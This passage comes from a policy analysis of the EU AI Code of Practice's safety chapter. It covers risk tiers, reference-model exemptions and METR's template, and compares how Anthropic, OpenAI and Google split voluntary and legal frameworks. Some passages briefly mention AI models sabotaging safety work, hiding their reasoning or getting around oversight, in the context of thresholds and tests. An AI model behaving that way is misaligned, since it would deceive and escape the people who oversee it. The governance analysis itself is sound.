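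If a light check gives a worrying result, the company must investigate more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment. The checks can therefore reveal that a model has moved towards a tier long before the company is ready to sell it. Monitoring after release has a similar purpose, because users may find abilities that the company's tests missed.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces a company's work on new models that add no danger to what the company already sells. The company can compare these models with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk.

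A reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, the document on the model's risks and safeguards. Models that were already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment. In either case, the company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It can assume that it knows its own models well enough. To use another company's model, it would need everything required for a full assessment, including the model's weights, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify.

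The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three requirements:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

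Suppose a company has assessed a large model and now trains a smaller one on its answers, with the same filters and no new tools. The large model scored 70% on tests of virology and 60% on tests of laboratory work, while the small one scores 50% and 45%. If the company foresees no new route to a weapon, the small model could qualify as "similarly safe or safer" with respect to CBRN risk. But if extra training in programming has made it clearly better than the large model at hacking, it will not qualify with respect to cyber offence.

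If the model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also does not have to update its Model Report every six months. It must still explain in the report why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

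Companies can use unassessed models from before July 2025 as references, but this gives them little help with their most advanced models, because a new model that outperforms an old one on the relevant tests will usually fail the comparison. The exemption matters most for smaller versions of recent models, and only if those versions have systemic risk.

### What a compliant tier could look like

METR wrote its template from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe the template's tiers and that the template's safeguards for each tier may not be sufficient. Still, the November 2025 version shows how a company might turn the Code's conditions into concrete definitions.

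| Risk | What the model can do | How the company would know |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | Carry out damaging attacks by itself at a cost no higher than that of human experts | It solves, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
| Cyber offence, tier 2 | Run sophisticated campaigns over several days and across several systems | The same test, with challenges that take 40 hours |
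| CBRN | Give non-experts guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people | It performs about as well on biology tests as three named models from 2025 |
| Loss of control, AI research | Complete realistic machine learning projects or greatly accelerate researchers' work | It completes, with 50% reliability, projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubles the speed of research work |
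| Loss of control, sabotage | Sabotage safety-critical work inside an AI company | It shows any of several signs, such as 80% reliability on software tasks longer than eight hours or evidence of hidden reasoning |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | Left blank |

The cyber tiers are the clearest example. The company collects hacking challenges, determines how long human experts need for each one, and gives them to the model. If the model solves half of the eight-hour challenges but only a tenth of the 40-hour ones, it has reached tier 1 but not tier 2. The tiers meet all three conditions because both describe a capability, the company can measure both, and the model has not reached tier 2.

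Each tier also has its own safeguards. At tier 1, METR would have the company protect the model's weights against most attackers, verify the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities, and monitor for criminal use. At tier 2, the protection would have to withstand sophisticated state attackers, and only thoroughly vetted users could use hacking abilities useful for both attack and defence.

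Numbers like these are easy to check but can quickly become outdated. In August 2025, METR's template had one cyber tier and set the AI research threshold at eight hours. By November, METR had added the second cyber tier and raised the AI research threshold to 40 hours.

### Testing OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is an example of an existing company tier that can be checked against Measure 4.1. Both of its conditions clearly describe capabilities. One concerns breaking into many well-defended critical systems, and the other concerns new kinds of attack.

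This tier is measurable up to a point. Experts can give a model a well-defended browser and see whether it finds a working attack, as they did with Astra. But OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how good their defences must be. This matters little if a model succeeds almost everywhere, but if it breaks into only two systems out of ten, careful evaluators could agree on every result and still disagree about the tier.

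The threshold does not meet the remaining condition for Astra. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, and the Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so it contains no cyber tier that Astra has yet to reach. The same threshold would have met the condition for OpenAI's earlier models, which had reached only High. OpenAI could meet the condition for Astra by defining a further tier in its separate Frontier Governance Framework. Google would have the same problem if a model reached its CBRN uplift level 1, because version 3.1 of its framework defines no level 2.

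### Where "measurable" is hard to meet

Hacking is easier to measure than help with weapons, because a model can attack a real computer system in a test, but no company can let volunteers build a biological weapon. For its CBRN tier, METR therefore compares a new model with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. METR presumes that a model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory, indicates otherwise.

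A company can apply this rule easily. However, the developers of those three models had not shown that the models could help a novice build a weapon. They took precautions because they thought the models might have reached their thresholds. The scores therefore mark the level at which developers became worried, which may be well below the level of real danger. A company could describe the danger directly instead of comparing scores, but it would then face the ambiguity that led Anthropic to give up its ladder.

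The problem extends beyond biology. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rely heavily on established benchmarks that were not designed to measure systemic risks. METR cautions that there is no clear way to infer a model's capacity for real-world harm from a benchmark score. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but notes that many cover only very specific aspects of safety, and that many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. He considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature and the evaluation of harmful manipulation still at an early stage.

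The Code requires a measurable tier for manipulation even though the science is weak, and METR's blank row shows how hard it is to set one. A company could count how often a model changes people's minds in an experiment. But the specified risk concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and a result from a few hundred volunteers may not apply to an election. The company can therefore meet the measurability requirement with such a test and still learn little about the danger.

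The Commission's published research offers limited guidance on how a company should divide the systemic-risk class into tiers. Joint Research Centre (2025) lists six external studies on general-purpose models, on subjects such as training computation, high-impact capabilities and the number of people a model reaches. They mostly address which models belong in the class. Vanschoren proposes a "tiered" approach, but his tiers are levels of testing, with the most expensive tests reserved for models that are very capable or intended for high-risk fields. His study also predates the final Code, and its editors state that it does not represent the Commission's position.

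A later paper by staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre examines how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden (Joint Research Centre, *New paper in Science*, 2026). A company has to make that trade-off for every tier it writes. It can repeat a cheap automated test at each check during training, while a long laboratory study may provide more information but finish after the model is on sale.

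## Whether a developer's own framework should also be its legal one

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each been publishing a safety policy for more than a year when the EU's Code of Practice called for a framework with risk tiers. Google seems to have expanded its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, to cover the new legal duties, and still has no other framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate compliance framework and kept the existing policy as a voluntary one. The choice affects which promises a regulator can enforce, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise more freely than one it made to satisfy a law.

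### California's law and the second documents

Anthropic wrote its compliance framework because of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

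Anthropic said that the new document would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that much of it came from practices it had followed for years. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law. Anthropic has since written this division into the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and will use separate documents where legal requirements "exceed or differ from" the policy.

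OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires in California and, in the EU, the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, the fuller document that signatories of the Code give to the AI Office. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and described the new document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI therefore appears to have three texts, of which only the Safety and Security Framework is not public.

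The two public documents differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law | "Baseline legal requirements", including those of SB 53 and the Code |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal thresholds for training computation | Models that meet the definitions in California or EU law |
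| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Unreleased models | Critical models need safeguards during development | Covered in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a summary of its framework for the EU. In February 2026, it said that it addresses the requirements of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code through public documentation "including" its Frontier Compliance Framework, which may or may not also be the EU summary. If it is, the December 2025 version was probably incomplete, because Anthropic's description of it mentions CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control but not harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the Code must assess. The lack of a published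 summary does not by itself show a breach, since the Code does not always require publication.

### The view that one document is enough

Researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, have argued that companies did not need separate compliance frameworks. One of them repeats this conclusion in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's April 2026 update, and "tentatively" welcomes Google's decision not to write one. The review refers readers to an earlier post for the full argument. In the update, Google now describes its risk management in five steps, from identifying a risk to deciding whether to accept what remains of it. The reviewer thinks this makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its legal obligations, such as those on when to reassess a new version of a model.

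A developer can at least write a single document to serve both purposes. METR's (2025) template draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of voluntary policies, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. The template was also easier to write than a real framework, because its hypothetical developer cannot be fined for breaking its commitments.

The laws and the policies overlap because legislators borrowed from the companies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly finds in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. If a law requires roughly what a company already publishes, a separate document for compliance may mostly repeat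 it. Williams and Freund point out that the Risk Reports in Anthropic's voluntary policy contain broadly the same information as the reports that SB 53 and the Code require.

In July 2025, Anthropic said that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. This could mean that Anthropic planned to use one document for both purposes, but it is also consistent with Anthropic later writing a new document based largely on the old one.

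### Which arrangement is clearer

Anthropic and OpenAI can define their terms more simply if they keep their own frameworks separate from their legal ones. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats, while SB 53 defines the term legally, with specific thresholds. A combined document would need both meanings, and readers would have to keep track of which one applied in each passage.

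A law may also require a company to assess risks that the company would leave out of its own policy. OpenAI no longer covers persuasion in the Preparedness Framework, but the Code requires it to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework therefore has a section on manipulation, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers. This lets OpenAI meet the legal requirement without changing its stated priorities. Google does something similar within a single document by labelling its manipulation threshold exploratory.

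But two documents can leave readers unsure what a company will do. OpenAI says its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for how the company decides on deployment. The newer framework has no rule about which document prevails if they disagree. A sentence committing OpenAI to follow the stricter one would remove most of this doubt.

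The compliance framework is clearer about who is responsible. OpenAI names its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU and gives that company's board oversight of systemic risk there. The GovAI review criticises Google's framework for not saying who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Google could add those details without writing a second document, so the omission is a weakness of its text rather than of the single-document approach.

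A single document mainly helps someone who wants to understand one company, but a regulator also has to compare companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office enforces the rules against definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Merging each company's documents would reduce the number of definitions but would not make Google's "severe" mean the same as OpenAI's. Lena instead proposes a public taxonomy that would make the companies' choices of definition visible without dictating them.

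### Promising more than the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both want room to promise things that no law requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks as well as describe the company's practices. Anthropic's policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. One goal is to start "moonshot" research projects that might achieve unprecedented levels of security.

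Making a framework legally binding could discourage ambitious safety goals. Suppose a company has ten such goals and expects to achieve about seven, but doesn't know which. In a voluntary policy, it can publish all ten and report on its progress. If it could be penalised for each failure, its lawyers might advise it to publish only the three or four it is sure of, and the public would learn less about what the company was trying to do.

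Defenders of a single document can reply that a legal minimum doesn't prevent a company from promising more. Google's April 2026 update is some evidence for this, because it strengthened a single framework to which legal duties already applied. SB 53 had taken effect, and Google was a signatory of the Code. The update added the lower Tracked Capability Levels and raised the security standard for models that reach a misuse threshold, with new measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. This is only one revision, however, and Google might have promised still more in a document with no legal role.

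### Changing a promise

The same companies also want to be able to revise their policies as they learn. In July 2025, Anthropic argued that the best policies can adapt alongside the technology, and cited its own as an example. After studying the threats and its models more closely, it had recently clarified which attackers its ASL-3 security measures were meant to stop. More recently, OpenAI planned to revise its Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the accompanying monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company that had to wait for a regulator's permission might have responded more slowly.

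However, companies can revise legal documents too. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents important updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. It must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. These steps take some work, but they would not stop OpenAI from adding a safeguard within days.

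Anthropic follows a similar procedure for changing its voluntary policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version, along with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. But when a policy is voluntary, no outside authority has the power to find the new version inadequate.

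In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. Two months later, it cited competition when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite removed an implied commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic made the change openly and explained it at length. But it was free to drop the commitment because the commitment was in its voluntary policy and not in its compliance framework.

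Williams and Freund were worried at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, and they point out that earlier versions already had an escape clause for cases where competitors took fewer precautions. Someone who prefers a single document could answer that a promise to pause should be hard to withdraw under competitive pressure. But if the document had been binding, Anthropic might never have made that promise, or might have written a much wider escape clause. A single document would therefore make promises more reliable, but companies might make fewer of them.

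The blogger thezvi goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". This is too strong for the current text. Anthropic says it will maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and commits to having a third party check roughly once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. These are commitments in the ordinary sense, although Anthropic can change them.

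### Legal exposure

Companies have a financial reason to keep ambitious promises out of a legal document. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, so the developer could be penalised for breaking any promise it adds there. Much of the language in voluntary policies is also vague. A company that promises to "sufficiently minimise" a risk cannot be certain that a court or regulator will agree that it has.

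Fear of penalties could also make a company less willing to admit that a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund describe this problem under Anthropic's old policy, where crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare one crossed. Legal penalties would strengthen that incentive, particularly where the tests are ambiguous and the company makes the judgement itself. But a regulator that can demand the evidence is more likely to notice when a company avoids an inconvenient conclusion.

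This argument depends on what the law punishes. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes making it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its framework, so that enforcement focuses on deliberate misconduct. If the law punished only lying, a company could include uncertain goals in its legal framework, label them as goals and report honestly when it missed them. It would then have much less reason to move them into a separate document. SB 53 also requires companies to comply with their frameworks.

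A voluntary framework can still be legally relevant even when the developer keeps a separate document for the Code. If OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that a type of model needs a particular safeguard, but omits that safeguard when assessing the same risk under the Code, the AI Office could ask why. The framework would not bind OpenAI as a law does, but it would be evidence of what the company had considered necessary and achievable.

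### Whether the binding text becomes the weaker one

Critics of separate frameworks can point out that OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as meeting "baseline" requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A company with two frameworks could advertise the stricter one but be legally accountable only for the easier one. If the stricter one became expensive to follow, the company could weaken it and still comply with the law.

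The existing documents do not fully support this worry, because the binding texts cover a broader range of harms than the voluntary ones. OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm includes incidents far smaller than those in its voluntary policy. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, but Anthropic removed all references to these from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removal, and suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

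The binding text looks weaker for models that OpenAI has not yet released. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework's safeguards to Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans", but the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases". The Frontier Governance Framework is a summary, and OpenAI's full framework for the AI Office may cover more. Article 55 of the AI Act also includes risks that arise from a model's development. But on the public evidence, OpenAI has promised more about unreleased models in the Preparedness Framework, which it can change more easily.

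The Code offers some protection against a weak legal text. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. A company would struggle to argue that a safeguard it already uses voluntarily is too advanced to count as state of the art. The protection is weaker for safeguards promised for future models, because the company can say it has not yet shown them to be feasible.

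### Cases that could settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from a model for which one company's two documents led to different decisions. The nearest example so far is Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold, and OpenAI promises in both documents not to release a model until its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI later released Astra, so the public record shows no conflict between the two.

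A better test would be if OpenAI trained a model that could design and produce a new pathogen without human help, and used it only for internal research. The Preparedness Framework would require safeguards during development, but the Frontier Governance Framework might not if OpenAI saw no sign that the model could get around oversight. If OpenAI then weakened the Preparedness Framework to avoid those safeguards, critics of separation would have a clear example of a company escaping an important promise because it was voluntary. If OpenAI instead accepted a long delay to keep the promise, that would support the view that voluntary policies can be effective.

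Anthropic could develop a model that is exceptionally good at hacking but reaches none of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Because that policy has no separate cyber threshold, only the compliance framework would clearly call for cyber safeguards. If Anthropic delayed the release to build them, this would show that the compliance framework had changed a decision. It would not show that the framework had to be a separate document, since a combined one could have included the same cyber tier.

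Google's future revisions could provide evidence about the single-document approach. If Google removed ambitious promises from its framework after a regulator tried to enforce them, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a strong argument for keeping such promises in a voluntary policy. That argument would be much weaker if Google kept adding stricter standards under active enforcement.

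## Whether the developers' frameworks fall short of the law, or the law asks too much

A company's documents must together satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act. Some researchers argue that the companies' frameworks cover only part of what the Code of Practice requires, while Meta and others have complained that the Code requires more than the Act does. Both criticisms could be right, because the first is about how the frameworks compare with the Code and the second is about how the Code compares with the Act. If the Code does require more than the Act, a company could fall short of the Code and still comply with the law.

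### The case that the frameworks fall short

The nine experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world", in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. They did not say that the companies' own frameworks were inadequate, but their chapter takes a different approach to choosing risks. Its recitals apply the precautionary principle to risks that science cannot yet fully assess, so weak data is not a reason to leave a risk out. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if it can measure that capability.

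CSET wrote in July 2025 that the chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited one assessment in which almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, and another in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The second figure covers a whole group of companies, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in particular. CSET also found the Code too weak on transparency, because it requires signatories to publish summaries only in limited cases.

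Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, wrote in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's framework thoroughly covered all four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and only partly addressed cyberattacks, while Meta's left out loss of control.

Papadatos also argued that companies should have been estimating risks rather than capabilities. They typically compared test results with a capability threshold, whereas the Code requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into one network in five. To estimate the risk, the company would also have to consider how many criminals might use the model, how often its safeguards would stop them, and how much damage the remaining attacks would do.

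The point about coverage became less true of Google in September 2025, when version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework added an exploratory threshold for manipulation. The framework already addressed CBRN, cyberattacks and misalignment, so it now addressed all four risks, though not all of them thoroughly.

### Looking for precedents

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, looked for passages matching each measure in a draft of the safety chapter. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the model cards that describe individual models, and found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most measures.

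This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the Code's requirements. It does not show that any company met all of them. Suppose a code has three measures, and three companies each follow two of them:

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company C | Yes | No | Yes |

Every measure in the Code has two precedents, but no company complies with the whole Code. In a matching passage, a company may also promise less than the measure requires, or describe something it does not do in practice. Stelling and colleagues say that their report does not indicate legal compliance and takes no position on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain.

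They also worked from the third draft, of March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the chapter in the final code has ten. Anthropic and Google have also replaced the policies they had in July 2025, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the same.

### Comparing whole frameworks

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared eight companies with the final Code. It used indicators from SaferAI, a research organisation that rates companies' risk management. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public framework to compare. The institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the other five companies' thresholds as mostly qualitative, with no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's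 thresholds and particular test results.

xAI was the main exception, but its numbers show that a precise threshold can still be a poor one. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The company did not connect either figure to a specific way that harm could occur, or say which safeguards it would add if a model missed the target.

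The Future of Life Institute also found gaps in how companies check their own work. The Code calls for signatories to assign someone to assure the board that risk management is adequate, with support from internal auditors. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audits, and Google's mentioned them only as an example of a possible safeguard. OpenAI's provided for independent audits of security, which are narrower than audits of risk management as a whole.

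The institute repeated the exercise in July 2026 with nine companies, adding Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so parts of both comparisons are now out of date:

| Company | Compared in November 2025 | Compared in July 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and the March 2026 Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4 |
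| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | The same | Still in force, alongside the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Still in force |

The 2026 comparison is therefore uneven. It credits Anthropic for its compliance framework but omits OpenAI's, which came out six days before the cut-off. A reader would conclude that OpenAI had no policy on manipulation, although its new framework has a section on it.

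Some of the 2025 gaps in Google's framework remained. Version 3.1 describes no audit function and names no board committee or executive responsible for risk. It also says Google would disclose information to governments only if a model reached a Critical Capability Level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The Code requires a Model Report for every model with systemic risk, however safe the company thinks it is. Google would not meet that requirement by following only its published framework.

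But a framework can omit something that the company does elsewhere. Google's contains no procedure for employees to report concerns, yet Google DeepMind described its internal whistleblowing policy to the institute in a survey. Mistral has signed the Code but has published no framework. The Code does not always require publication, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a complete framework, but outsiders can only compare what companies publish.

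A panel of independent experts then graded the companies, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google a C and Mistral an F for their safety frameworks. These grades don't measure compliance with the Code, because the reviewers saw its measures as background and could weigh the evidence as they wished. For example, they criticised the leading companies for rarely using quantitative thresholds, although the Code requires tiers to be measurable but not necessarily numerical.

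They also objected that all the developers allow themselves to relax their rules if competitors do not follow similar ones. This criticism matches the law more closely, because the AI Office has told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes company frameworks as covering only some kinds of risk and rarely using explicit numerical thresholds. It adds that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits. The comparisons with the Code also mostly test what companies have written, so a company's practice may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

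Outsiders can check how companies explain changes to their frameworks. The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why each version differs from the last. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks with what the companies said about the changes. Companies were more likely to leave a change unmentioned if it weakened the framework than if it strengthened it, both overall and in seven of eight pairs of versions. Only a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, revealed more than half of the important changes. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the usual announcement or list of changes would often fall short of what the Code requires.

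### The case that the Code asks too much

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons were that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

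Kaplan did not say which measures he had in mind, but three in the Code are candidates because the four duties in Article 55 do not mention them. The Code asks companies to forecast when a future model will reach the next risk tier, promote a "healthy risk culture" among staff, and keep documents for at least ten years. A company could reasonably say that it had agreed to make its models safe and that its internal management is its own business.

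The complaint about uncertainty also has some basis. The Code often requires "appropriate" measures, and companies have to work out what that means. A signatory must choose its own risk tiers without knowing whether the AI Office will accept them. Even a signatory that follows the whole Code gets no presumption of conformity. Meta might therefore see signing as making many extra promises with no guarantee that keeping them will be enough.

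Other companies were more worried about timing. Papadatos mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. According to The Decoder, Mistral was among the European companies that asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. It later signed the Code, which suggests that it could accept the content.

Another objection is that the Code turns unsettled science into rules, most clearly on manipulation. In 2025, Anthropic knew that highly persuasive models might be dangerous and consulted experts about them. According to the Future of Life Institute, it concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Papadatos counted this omission as a gap in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could reply that it left manipulation out because nobody knew how to set a sensible threshold, and that a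 made-up one would not make anyone safer.

Even supporters of the Code accept part of this. Papadatos would like regulators to set explicit limits on acceptable risk, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. But he concedes that such limits are hard to set for every AI risk while the field is so young. For engineered pandemics, AI developers have no record comparable to the decades of flights and accidents that aviation regulators can learn from.

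### How the Commission and the drafters replied

The Commission refused to delay the rules. It said companies that declined to sign the Code would have to show compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. The Code is voluntary, so it cannot formally add to the Act.

This reply is weaker in practice. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, point out that the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. If the AI Office judged every alternative by how closely it resembled the Code, a company that refused to sign would have much the same duties as one that signed. The reply therefore depends on whether the Commission accepts methods that differ from the Code but work as well.

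The charge of overreach also has a legal answer. Under Article 56 of the Act, codes of practice should cover procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, including documentation, in proportion to those risks. This supports the rules on record-keeping and forecasting, since a company needs some idea of future risks to prepare for them. It is a less obvious basis for a measure on workplace culture, although staff who fear retaliation may hide the problems that a risk assessment is meant to find.

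The drafters tried to deal with immature science by leaving room for methods to change. In the third draft, they had already dropped key performance indicators, which were specific measures of whether a signatory was keeping its commitments. The final chapter says companies should receive recognition for other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

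However, this flexibility increases legal uncertainty. Companies would know how to comply if the Code required a model to fail a particular hacking test, but that test might be useless within a year. Requiring an "appropriate" test lets companies keep up with the science, but they cannot be sure that the AI Office will agree with their choice. Critics cannot expect the Code to be both more definite and less prescriptive. A delay might have helped with both if researchers had used it to develop better tests, but the risks would have kept growing in the meantime.

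Unlike Meta, OpenAI regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules. *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*, a Reuters report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected his company would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Both companies did sign, which suggests that they did not consider the burden prohibitive. It does not prove that the Code stays within the Act, because a company might accept some excessive measures in return for an easier relationship with the regulator.

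Meta has since moved closer to the Code without signing it. Its April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control, which Papadatos had criticised Meta for leaving out. The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with more detailed threat modelling, though the institute found no evaluations for manipulation. Meta may have made these changes because of the AI Act, because of new American state laws, or because its models had become more capable.

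### Whether the Code mainly records existing practice

Soder and Prović take a position between the two criticisms. They say the Code's safety framework mirrors policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. In their view, the Code gives legal weight to emerging international norms and differs from them mainly in being more specific and easier to enforce. At the Seoul summit, for example, companies agreed to have a risk management framework, while the Code also specifies risks that the framework must cover, when to test for them and how to document the results. Prović works at the AI Office, but the paper gives Soder and Prović's own views.

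Stelling and colleagues' findings support this view, as does CSIS's comparison of the Code with American state laws and the Seoul commitments. CSIS found broad agreement on methods, such as assessing and reducing risks and protecting model weights, but less agreement on what the rules should govern. The same is true of the companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all testing models against capability thresholds before the Code existed, but they had not all agreed to test for the same four risks or to send a regulator a report on each model.

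Anthropic's treatment of manipulation shows that the law has done more than record existing company practice. By March 2026, its Frontier Compliance Framework had two tiers for manipulation, which the Future of Life Institute lists as new. One covers models that help build the infrastructure for a manipulation campaign, and the other covers models that can run and adapt a campaign themselves. Anthropic calls its approach exploratory, and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for manipulation. The company has been able to write the tiers, but it has not yet shown that it can reliably tell when a model reaches one.

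## What brings a model under each set of rules

A company needs to know something about a model's capabilities before it can place the model in one of its risk tiers. The AI Act's initial test is the amount of computation used to train the model, which the company can work out before the model exists. The Act's systemic-risk rules can therefore cover models that aren't dangerous and miss some that are.

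### The presumption at 10^25 operations

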